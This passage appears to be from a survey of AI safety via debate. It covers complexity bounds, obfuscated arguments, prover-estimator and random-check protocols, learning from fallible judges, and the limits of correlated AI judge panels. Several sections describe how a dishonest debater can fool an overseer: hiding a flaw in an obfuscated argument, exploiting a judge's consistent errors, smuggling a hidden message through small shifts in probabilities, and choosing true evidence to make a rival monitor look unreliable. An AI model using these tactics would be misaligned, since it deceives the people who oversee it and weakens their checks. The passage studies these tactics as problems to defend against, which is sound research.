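Suppose Alice says that the 4,000-line code change is safe, and Bob says it isn't. Bob points out that the change downloads a file from an unknown server. Alice replies that line 2,210 discards any file without a valid signature. Bob replies that line 1,875 turns this check off in test mode, which anyone can switch on. If Alice has no answer, the reviewer has to check only a few lines. The debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters always make their best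 move, that path gives the same verdict as the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a novice can't judge a champion's move but can count the score at the end of a game between champions.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Whether this is true when people judge real AI systems is an empirical question, but complexity theory describes ideal conditions under which it is true.

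### Turns and quantifiers

Suppose the judge is a polynomial-time program H, and the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". The problems they can settle depend on who gets to speak. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Turns | Question about the back door | Form | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Does it open at this setting? | H(q) | P |
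| Alice | Does it open at some setting? | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Bob | Does it stay closed at every setting? | ∀y H(q, y) | coNP |
| Alice, then Bob | Can an administrator fix half the switches so that it stays closed whatever users do with the rest? | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Alternating, polynomially many | If an attacker and a defender set the switches in turn, can the attacker always get in? | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … | PSPACE |

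Alice's turn corresponds to ∃ because she needs only one move that works, and Bob's corresponds to ∀ because her claim must hold against every reply he could make.

In the third row, Alice can show that code is safe without a short proof that all 2⁶⁰ settings of its 60 switches are harmless. If a bad setting existed, a perfect Bob would name it, and the judge could confirm it with one test. Bob's failure to name one proves that the code is safe, but only because he would have found any bad setting.

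Debates with a fixed number of turns, k, can settle the problems in the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. Most researchers believe that each extra turn lets debates settle more problems, but proving this would also prove that P differs from NP.

### Why the limit is PSPACE

Debates of polynomial length can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can work out who wins. The program goes through the possible debates one at a time and stores only the current one and, for each turn, whether any move tried so far leads to a win. This may take exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

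Debates can also decide every problem in PSPACE. Suppose a computation uses 60 bits of memory, so it either stops within 2⁶⁰ steps or loops forever. Alice claims that it ends in "yes" and states what the memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the computation doesn't end as she says, and Bob picks that half. Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 60 rounds they are disputing a single step, which the judge checks. If Alice has told the truth, every step is correct and Bob can't win.

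The same method works for counting. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six:

- She says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second group, which contains only 11 and 13.
- She says that one is from 8 to 11 and two are from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second group again.
- She says that 13 is one of these and that the other is 14 or 15. Bob disputes this last pair.
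- She has to name one, and chooses 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5.

To count the primes below 2⁶⁰, the debaters would need to halve the range 60 times. The judge would only have to check some additions and test whether one number is prime.

Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1976 that polynomial-length debates capture PSPACE, as Drucker recounts in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. Irving and colleagues applied the result to training AI. They call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

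### Other ways to question a prover

Complexity theorists have also studied judges who question provers that are all on the same side. These provers have unlimited computing power and may lie, while the judge is limited to polynomial time. Changing one part of this setup can change the complexity class of the problems the judge can decide.

| Arrangement | Problems the judge can settle |
| --- | --- |
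| One written proof | NP |
| One prover, predictable questions | NP |
| One prover, random questions, a fixed number of rounds | AM, which contains NP and may equal it |
| One prover, random questions, polynomially many rounds | PSPACE |
| Two provers who can't communicate, random questions | NEXP |

Conversation adds nothing if the prover can predict the questions, because the prover could write out the whole exchange in advance as a proof.

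Random questions seem to help. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prover who claims that two networks are different, meaning that no renaming of the nodes turns one into the other. The judge secretly picks one network, shuffles the names and asks which it was. The prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and has about one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row. Nobody knows how to write a short proof of such a claim for every pair of networks. The judge can send all 20 shuffled networks at once, so one question and one reply are enough. More generally, allowing any larger fixed number of rounds does not let the judge settle any more problems than one question and one reply do.

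With polynomially many rounds, the class grows to PSPACE, as Adi Shamir showed around 1990. Drucker describes an interactive proof as a debate in which one player makes completely random moves. Replacing Bob with coin tosses therefore does not shrink the class in this setting.

Separating two provers helps because neither can adapt its answer to the other's question. Suppose they claim to know a way to split a network into two groups so that at least 90% of the links run between the groups. The judge picks a random link and asks each prover which group one of its ends is in, choosing the end at random for each prover. They pass if their answers match when they were asked about the same end and differ when they were asked about different ends. Provers who know such a split can pass at least 95% of the time. If no split has more than 60% of the links running between groups, they pass at most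 90% of the time. A single prover who saw both questions could always pass without knowing any split.

The judge receives only two bits, however large the network is. Similar methods let a judge check proofs of exponential length, which gives the class NEXP. A fixed number of rounds is enough for this, and adding a third prover does not enlarge the class. Ji and colleagues proved that if the two provers share entangled quantum particles, the judge can confirm that a program eventually stops, even though Turing proved that no procedure can decide whether every program stops.

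Debates can also use separation. In a method Beth Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020, a debater can question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. This extends debate to NEXP. Unlike PSPACE, NEXP has been proved to be larger than NP.

One prover and random questions are enough for PSPACE, but two debaters can also handle computations that depend on human judgment. In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's result fails when the computation depends on a black box, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. Shamir's proof turns the computation into algebra, and nobody has a formula for a reviewer's opinion. Debate still works because Alice and Bob can narrow their dispute to one step, and the judge can ask the reviewer about that step.

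### How much the judge has to read

In the debates described so far, the judge reads everything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits, counting both the input and the debate, that a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict, provided that the debater on the correct side plays perfectly. The judge can use the bits already read to choose which bit to read next, and the debate can be as long as the debaters like.

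Their main theorem is that a function has a debate query complexity of O(log n), meaning at most a constant times log n for inputs of n bits, exactly when it is in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the judge may have extra instructions of polynomial length, which can depend on n but not on the particular input. The judge therefore needs to read only O(log n) bits to decide any function that efficient debate can decide.

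The judge can't do much better. If the function depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, so at least 20 for an input of a million bits. Each bit read has two possible values, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can look at no more than 2^ℓ − 1 positions across all possible debates. Input bits outside those positions can't affect the verdict.

### The cross-examination proof

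The upper bound comes from a debate about a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes the function, and Alice claims that it outputs 0.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob gives the number of one gate where her value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points to the output gate if she has written 1 there.
3. The judge reads this number, which takes log₂ s bits.
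4. The judge reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which takes three more bits, and checks whether they fit. If an input comes from outside the circuit, the judge reads the real one.

If the output really is 0, Alice can write the correct values, and Bob has no error to point to. If the output is 1, she can't write 0 for it without making an error, because correct gates applied to the real input would give 1. Bob finds the error and wins. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, with the logarithm rounded up.

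| Gates in the circuit | Bits the judge reads |
| --- | --- |
| A thousand | 13 |
| A million | 23 |
| A billion | 33 |
| A trillion | 43 |

For the trillion-gate circuit, the judge reads about as much information as there is in a thirteen-digit number.

Alice has to write everything down to get this saving. In another protocol, the debaters start at the output and take turns choosing which input to follow back, until they reach a bit that the judge can check. The judge reads one bit for each layer of the circuit. This works well for shallow circuits, but if a million gates form a single chain, the judge reads about a million bits instead of 23.

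To extend the result to PSPACE, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to the judge. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate, and a judge would need a circuit of size m to decide it. Alice then writes out every step of that judge's computation, and Bob points to an error. The new judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits and checks one step. If m is n^c, the new judge reads c·log₂ n + 3 bits.

Conversely, O(log n) bits of reading are never enough for a function outside PSPACE/poly. The proof again uses the limit on positions. A judge who reads a·log₂ n bits could look at fewer than n^a positions. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The judge's instructions also fit in a table of polynomial size, which can serve as the extra instructions in PSPACE/poly.

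### Why harder problems need little more reading

The debaters do nearly all the work. For a harder function, Alice must write out a longer computation and Bob must search it, but the judge only needs the address of one step. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit to that address.

The number of bits the judge reads is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. It is easy to find out whether a million-bit input has an odd number of 1s, and the judge needs to read between 20 and 23 bits. When the paper appeared, nobody could prove that any particular function in NP needs 26 or more for an input of that size. Such a proof would show that the function requires a circuit of at least 8n gates, and the best known lower bound for any function in NP was about 5n.

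Letting the judge toss coins hardly changes the minimum. Even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit input. For each input bit, there are two inputs that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers. The same debate can take place on both, so a judge who doesn't read that bit can't tell them apart.

An older result appears to contradict this, but it counts only the bits of the debate that the judge reads and lets the judge read the input freely. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves that for every problem in PSPACE, a judge who tosses O(log n) coins can decide with high probability after reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however large the input is. The debaters also have to write in an error-correcting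 code, which spreads the effects of a lie so widely that random checks are likely to find it. The judge decides where to look by tossing coins, whereas in cross-examination Bob decides.

### What lies outside

Most functions are outside PSPACE/poly, because there are far more functions than ways for a judge to read a few bits. For a typical function of 1,000 bits, the judge has to read about 990 bits of the input and debate combined, so debate saves the judge almost no reading. The halting problem is also outside the class.

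The class boundary at O(log n) is exact, but there is no gap between the functions inside it and those outside, and the number of bits the judge must read rises gradually beyond it. For example, some functions of a million bits depend on only the first 1,000, in a way that has no pattern, and the judge must read about 990 bits to decide them. Others depend in the same way on the first 2,000 and require the judge to read about 1,990.

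Debate also can't settle a question if the judge never sees the evidence. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, where arguing about whether the coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals it. For similar reasons, the judge must be able to trust any parts of the input that the debaters quote.

### What unlimited debaters and a perfect judge contribute

Some debates need little computing power. For a million-gate circuit, Alice has to compute the gates and Bob has to check them, which takes a computer well under a second, so the 23-bit bound applies to debaters that could exist. Proving that a back door stays closed at all 2⁶⁰ settings is harder, because Bob may have to search all of them. In the midpoint protocol, Alice may have to run the computation to find out what its memory contains. With 60 bits of memory, the computation could take 2⁶⁰ steps, or about 36 years at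 a billion steps a second. With 100 bits, it could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2018 protocol assumes debaters with no computational limits. If Bob lacks the computing power to find Alice's error, the judge can follow the rules and still accept a false answer. Obfuscated arguments exploit this limitation. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether the logarithmic bound holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

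The PSPACE theorem also depends on choosing the right judge. For each problem in PSPACE, there is some program H for which perfect play leads to the correct answer. Developers with a human judge can't choose H this way, and perfect play before a person leads to whichever answer is easiest to defend to that person. The judge can read so little only if Alice knows how the judge works, because she has to write out the judge's computation gate by gate. She can't do this for a human reviewer, and may not be able to for a large language model.

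Finally, the judge must not make mistakes. A judge who misreads one bit in a hundred will make at least one mistake in about a fifth of debates with 23 bits. If the mistakes are random, reading each bit five times and taking the majority lowers this to about one debate in 4,000. Rereading doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. If the judge always accepts one kind of false step, a dishonest Alice can win by making that her only error.

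## Debate with limited debaters and a fallible judge

In the protocols for ideal debate, Bob has to find Alice's false step. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often make this impossible. They had asked people to debate physics questions, and thought that AI systems with limited computing power might have the same problem.

### Obfuscated arguments

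In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that some step is false, but neither can tell which. Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob would have to factor the number to know which claim to attack, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, and Alice halves the chosen range after each guess, the chance that the remaining range contains the factor after ten rounds is about one in a thousand.

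Debaters can also build such arguments from ordinary claims. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, a debater with a wrong answer looks for a sub-claim that would support it and has about a 50% chance of being true. She asserts both that the sub-claim is true and that it implies her answer. At least one of these claims must be false, but her opponent doesn't know which. She then uses the same method to defend whichever claim he attacks. Barnes and Christiano could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

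The judge can't simply reject long arguments in which Bob suspects a hidden flaw, because an honest argument can be just as long and Bob can make the same complaint about it. Every step of the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest one, so the judge may have to check most of the steps to tell them apart.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only arguments that are small or robust. An argument is small if random checks would find a single flaw in it, and robust if its conclusion is true unless many of its steps are false. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where a judge who may toss coins can check a written proof. Even so, they called the problem a possible "quantitative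 limitation", because the maximum size of an argument depends on how much computation the developer can afford.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make Alice write out her whole argument in advance. For a code change, she would have to document how and why every piece works, which gives up most of the savings from debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short path through the argument but no longer require Bob to find the flaw:

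1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, forecasts how likely each combination of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks Bob has got wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

If Alice correctly names the direction of Bob's error, she earns points in proportion to its size. At the last step, the error is the gap between his forecast and the person's judgment. At earlier steps, it is the gap between the probability he gave a claim and the probability implied by his forecasts for the claim's parts.

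Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which. Bob forecasts that one of them is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. The sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case his forecast for it is off by only one percentage point and she earns almost nothing.

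The proof shows that for any given Alice, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can limit what she earns from false answers, on average over the questions. "Comparable" allows for a large factor here, because the bound on Bob's work grows as 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims and infeasible for a hundred. The proof also gives no practical way to find this Bob, because it constructs him by repeatedly comparing his forecasts with correct answers that nobody has.

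Training may therefore fail to find the strategies that the theorem guarantees. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator to debate questions about long passages of text. The models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses instead of learning to argue truthfully. However, each model had only a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

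### Why some true arguments lose

Bob can use the same forecasts against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true and her conclusion depends on every one of them. Bob again forecasts that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his forecast for each sub-claim is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can't point to a large error in any of them.

The protocol therefore needs a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The argument with 100 necessary sub-claims has ρ = 100. If a conclusion needs only a majority of its sub-claims to be true and most are clearly true, ρ can be below 4.

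The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability with conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to other sub-claims. Its main theorem was wrong as a result. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and became co-authors. The corrected version, from July 2026, defines stability with the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it, she is guaranteed a minimum reward for being honest. If all her arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true. The guarantee against false answers doesn't depend on stability, so as arguments become more delicate, the protocol becomes less useful but still guards against false answers. For example, a developer might have to reject a safe code change because its safety depends on every one of 4,000 lines. Rejecting a safe change is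 better than accepting an unsafe one, but it gives the developer a reason to switch to a laxer check.

### Checking at random

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Li and colleagues replace Bob's forecasts with random checks:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. She loses if her answers don't support her claim under a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand.
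2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If this sensitivity, ρ, exceeds a fixed limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d levels, a person judges the sub-claim they have reached. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many bits an algorithm has to read. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing Alice's answers would change the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this equals the ρ in the definition of stability.

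Suppose a code change counts as safe if its signature check works and at least two of its three test suites are sound, and Alice says all four are fine. The signature check is a sensitive block by itself, so it gets a weight of 1. Any two test suites also form a sensitive block, so each suite gets a weight of 1/2, for a total of ρ = 2.5. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, which is 40% for the signature check and 20% for each suite. If the change is unsafe, the signature check is broken or at least two suites are unsound, so Bob has at least a 40% chance of picking a false sub-claim.

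The same reasoning works in general. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Their total weight is at least 1 out of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, she has another false claim to defend at the next level. After d levels, the person sees a false answer from her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

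Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false, so hiding the flaw doesn't help her. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob had to adapt to a particular Alice, and the guarantee held only on average over the questions.

### How depth multiplies the cost

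Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on whether most of 99 sub-claims are true, such as that each of 99 published papers supports it, and she says that k of the sub-claims are true. At least k − 49 of those k answers must be wrong to overturn the majority, so each of the k answers gets a weight of 1/(k − 49), and ρ = k/(k − 49).

The table is for a tree in which every claim depends on 99 sub-claims in this way, over five levels. About 3ρ^d debates are enough to catch a false answer with 95% probability, for the same reason that about 3/ε clean tests are enough to rule out a failure rate of ε. Each debate ends with one human judgment, assumed here to take ten minutes.

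| Sub-claims that Alice says are true | ρ | ρ⁵ | Judgments needed | Reviewer-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 2.0 | 30 | 91 | 15 |
| 66 | 3.9 | 900 | 2,600 | 440 |
| 55 | 9.2 | 65,000 | 190,000 | 32,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 312 million | 940 million | 156 million |

With 20,000 hours a year, the reviewers in the earlier illustration could finish the case with 66 sub-claims in about eight days, but the case with 55 would take more than a year and a half, and the case with 50 would take nearly 8,000 years. With 50 of 99, a single false sub-claim overturns the majority, so Bob can do no better than search at random through everything Alice says is true.

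Debate gets harder gradually as ρ rises, with no value at which it suddenly stops working. But with many levels, even a modest increase in ρ can make the work required prohibitive. Going from 66 to 55 true sub-claims multiplies that work by 2.4 with one level, 73 with five and more than 5,000 with ten. When ρ is high, one more true sub-claim can make a large difference. Going from 50 to 51 lowers ρ from 50 to 25.5, which cuts the work with five levels to about a twenty-ninth.

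Debate can also take a lot of work when ρ is small. If Alice keeps splitting a calculation into two halves that must both be correct, ρ is only 2, but a million steps require 20 levels, and ρ raised to the number of levels is 2²⁰, or about a million. The judge had to read only 23 bits to settle a dispute about a million-gate circuit when Bob could recompute everything, but if Bob can only guess where the error is, debate takes at least as much work as checking every step.

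### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than the random checks if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers without analysing how they reach them. If every step in a tree of sub-claims has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least 0.9ρ^d judgments to give the right verdict at least 95% of the time, whatever people would say about the sub-claims at the bottom. The random checks need about 3ρ^d, at most about three times as many as the best possible method.

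To prove this, Li and colleagues start from a tree whose conclusion is true. For any checker that asks m questions, they find a set of judgments at the bottom of the tree that would reverse the conclusion if changed, and that the checker looks at with probability at most m/ρ^d. If those judgments were changed, the checker would usually miss the change and give the same verdict, which would now be wrong.

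The bound applies to a given tree, so Alice may be able to save effort by splitting the question differently. It also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. If all 99 papers relied on the same dataset, one judgment about the dataset might settle them all. The black-box assumption is harder to avoid. Shamir's algebraic proof avoids it for ordinary computations, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could avoid it for human judgment. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about people would help, or whether Bob could better use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

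### Precise and fuzzy questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the hope that all relevant questions fall into two classes. Some, such as mathematical proofs, depend on every step. Others, such as whether a drug works, draw on many pieces of uncertain evidence, and a few errors need not change the answer. Debaters could then write machine-checkable proofs for the first class and use prover-estimator debate for the second.

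This dichotomy would be useful, but nobody has proved it, and there are reasons to doubt it. A scientific question on which 55 of 99 papers agree is neither precise nor robust. Code review also mixes the two types. Formal proofs can settle only some of its questions, and on the rest, a single harmful line can outweigh any amount of favourable evidence.

### When the judge makes mistakes

As in ideal debate, a dishonest Alice can exploit any mistake that the judge always makes. Random mistakes are less serious but can still make dishonesty hard to detect. In the case with 66 of 99 sub-claims and five levels, 2,600 debates should expose a dishonest Alice about three times. If the judge misjudges one sub-claim in a hundred, an honest Alice loses about 26 of those debates and a dishonest one about 29, a difference too small to rely on. Taking the majority of five independent judgments reduces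 the honest Alice's expected losses to about 0.03, but requires five times as many judgments.

Whether debate corrects a judge's mistakes may depend on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference between human and AI judges that matters for any developer who hopes to save money by replacing people with a cheap model.

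### Learning from verdicts

Debaters also have to learn what convinces the judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, an adversary poses one case after another. A Proposer predicts the label and argues for it, a Responder replies, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know only a list of possible judges, each with its own way of deciding. They never see the true label, and the verdict can be wrong if they argue badly.

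The paper defines a debate learning dimension, an analogue of the Littlestone dimension from ordinary online learning. It uses a tree with a branch for every prediction and exchange of arguments that the debaters might choose. At each node, the adversary gives a verdict and poses the next case. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force, whichever branches the debaters follow, while keeping all its verdicts consistent with some judge on the list. Because the true labels stay hidden, the debaters must count the mistakes they would have made so far under each judge that is still possible. For debaters who cooperate and don't randomise, the dimension equals the best achievable limit on mistakes.

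When the debaters cooperate, both try to learn the correct labels, and the Responder objects only to help the judge reach them. Competing debaters may have less reason to learn. If the Responder's score is the number of debates it loses, every strategy is equally good in the worst case, because a perfect Proposer would win every time. The paper therefore suggests counting only the debates that the Responder could have won.

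Even with this better score, competition can fail where cooperation succeeds. Suppose one type of code change keeps coming back, and the judge always labels it correctly whatever the debaters say. All other changes are new and safe, but for each one the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments will convince the judge. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because a single verdict reveals the label of the recurring type. A competing Proposer must lose half its debates if every change is new. A Proposer that also guesses at random on the recurring type does no worse in the worst case, so it is optimal under the theory. But if only the recurring type comes up, this Proposer will continue to mislabel it half the time indefinitely.

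The proof shows that optimal competitive play doesn't guarantee learning, which is weaker than the paper's claim that such cases are impossible to learn through competition. A Proposer that remembers the verdict on the recurring type is also optimal by the same standard, and it learns. To ensure learning, developers would need to reward something more specific than the worst-case record.

### What k wrong verdicts can do

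When the judge gives some wrong verdicts, cooperating debaters can make far more mistakes than the judge. For every d, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* constructs a problem of dimension d in which k wrong verdicts force the debaters to make a number of mistakes proportional to kd.

In the construction, the debaters face the same case repeatedly and have 4d possible arguments. If the true label is "safe", no argument changes the judge's verdict of "safe". If it is "harmful", exactly one argument convinces the judge that the case is harmful. Each debate tests two arguments, so 2d debates test them all. Debaters who alternate between the two labels during this search make d mistakes and then know the true label.

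If the adversary can falsify k verdicts, it can make the judge reject the convincing argument the first k times it comes up. The debaters then have to test every argument more than k times to be sure that none works, and until then they can only guess. For d = 20 and k = 10, they make about 200 mistakes. The paper gives a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on any problem of dimension d, or 3,200 here. Together, these results show that growth in proportion to kd is unavoidable, but that the number of mistakes need not grow any faster.

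In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label after each prediction, and wrong labels do much less harm than wrong verdicts do in debate. With k wrong labels and a Littlestone dimension of L, the learner makes at most k mistakes plus a term proportional to √(kL) + L. If both dimensions are 20 and 1% of a million verdicts or labels are wrong, then k is 10,000. The online learner's error rate is close to 1%, but the debaters' can be about 20%.

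The debaters do so badly because the adversary uses its false verdicts only on the one argument that matters. If the same number of errors were random, repeated debates would soon reveal the convincing argument. But real judges can come close to this adversarial case if they consistently miss the kind of evidence that would expose a flaw.

Random errors can also produce a threshold. In another of the paper's examples, every case has the same unknown label, and for each case one of four pairs of arguments misleads the judge. Debaters who argue at random get a correct verdict three quarters of the time, so they can soon find the label by taking the majority of past verdicts. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random share m of debates, whatever the debaters say, a verdict is correct with probability 0.75(1 − m).

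| Share of debates with a forced wrong verdict | Probability of a correct verdict | Verdicts needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 60% | about 65 |
| 30% | 52.5% | about 1,100 |
| One third | 50% | No number is enough |

The paper proves that when the judge's error rate is one third, verdicts carry no information about the label, and every strategy is wrong half the time. If the debaters saw labels directly, they could tolerate any rate of random errors below one half. The difficulty of learning rises smoothly as the judge gets worse, but it grows without limit as the error rate approaches one third.

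### True evidence, selectively chosen

A debater can win honestly and still influence what the judge believes about other questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice can prove this in several ways. If she wants to blame the maintenance crew, she can choose true evidence that points towards neglect. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also forms an opinion about the crew, whose conduct nobody debated. In a code review, an agent could similarly prove that its change is safe with true examples that make a rival monitor look unreliable.

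Holland and colleagues model this as a debater who reports a series of probabilities and shifts each one slightly up or down to convey a hidden message. Bob has to tolerate small inaccuracies because honest estimates also vary, so no single report reveals what she is doing. Over many rounds, however, the shifts can add up to a clear message without noticeably reducing her chance of winning.

They propose letting Bob also challenge a run of reports that all lean the same way. Allowing longer runs lets him detect smaller shifts, but the judge has to do more work to settle each challenge. The method limits only this strategy, and Alice can still choose which true evidence to present.

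## How repetition, scale and selection produce thresholds

Taking the majority of several judgments corrects for a judge's random mistakes, but it can also turn a gradual difference into a sharp one. A large enough panel of judges is almost always right when its members are slightly better than a coin toss, and almost always wrong when they are slightly worse.

### Majority votes

Suppose each judge on a panel is right about a code change with probability p, independently of the others, and the panel follows the majority.

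| Judges | Panel is right if p = 45% | Panel is right if p = 55% | Range of p that takes the panel from 5% to 95% right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 5% to 95% |
| 11 | 37% | 63% | 27% to 73% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% | 42% to 58% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 47.4% to 52.6% |

At p = 55%, a panel of 101 casts an average of 56 correct votes, give or take 5, and needs 51 for a majority. A panel of 1,001 casts an average of 551, give or take 16, and needs 501. The average lead grows in proportion to n, the number of judges, but the random variation grows only as √n, so chance matters less as the panel grows. The transition window in the last column shrinks as 1/√n.

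The position of the threshold depends on the voting rule. The reviewers in the earlier illustration miss 82% of harmful changes in two hours, so a majority vote of three would miss 91%. If one objection is enough to block a change, fifteen reviewers would miss only 5%, the same as one reviewer who spends thirty hours. But this rule also blocks more harmless changes.

### Chains

A chain succeeds only if every step does. If ten independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 35% of the time. Raising each step to 99% raises the chain to about 90%. This matters for plans in which each generation of AI models checks the next, because one unsound check can undermine all the later ones.

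If each of k steps fails with a small probability ε, the chain succeeds with probability about e^(−kε). A ten-step chain goes from 5% to 95% success as the accuracy of each step rises from 74% to 99.5%. For a thousand steps, the range is 99.7% to 99.995%. Both ranges require the developer to cut the error rate by a factor of 50 to 60, although the second threshold looks much sharper. A developer who halves the error rate every year needs about six years to go from 5% to 95% success, however long the chain is. Mathematicians call such a threshold coarse, because the range of error rates it spans stays proportional to the critical error rate as the chain gets longer.

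Majority voting can make a chain of steps more reliable. If five independent judges, each right 90% of the time, vote on every step, the majority is right 99.1% of the time and a chain of ten steps succeeds 92% of the time.

### The ceiling from shared errors

All these gains depend on judges making different mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of cases. Every judge is wrong on the same 10%, such as flaws in build scripts that nobody opens. On the other 90%, each judge errs independently one time in nine.

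| Judges | Panel is wrong if all errors are independent | Panel is wrong if half the errors are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 101 | less than one in a billion | 10.0% |

A developer who tolerates a 5% error rate can meet that limit with nine independent judges, but no number of judges who share this blind spot would be enough.

Statisticians summarise the loss with the correlation ρ between two judges' errors, which is 0.44 in this example. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among n judges as p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. As n grows, the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ rather than zero. The n judges therefore give the same variance as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. For the nine judges in the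 table, it is about two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found almost the same figure for real AI judges. Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their verdicts were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models like them could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable minority readings.

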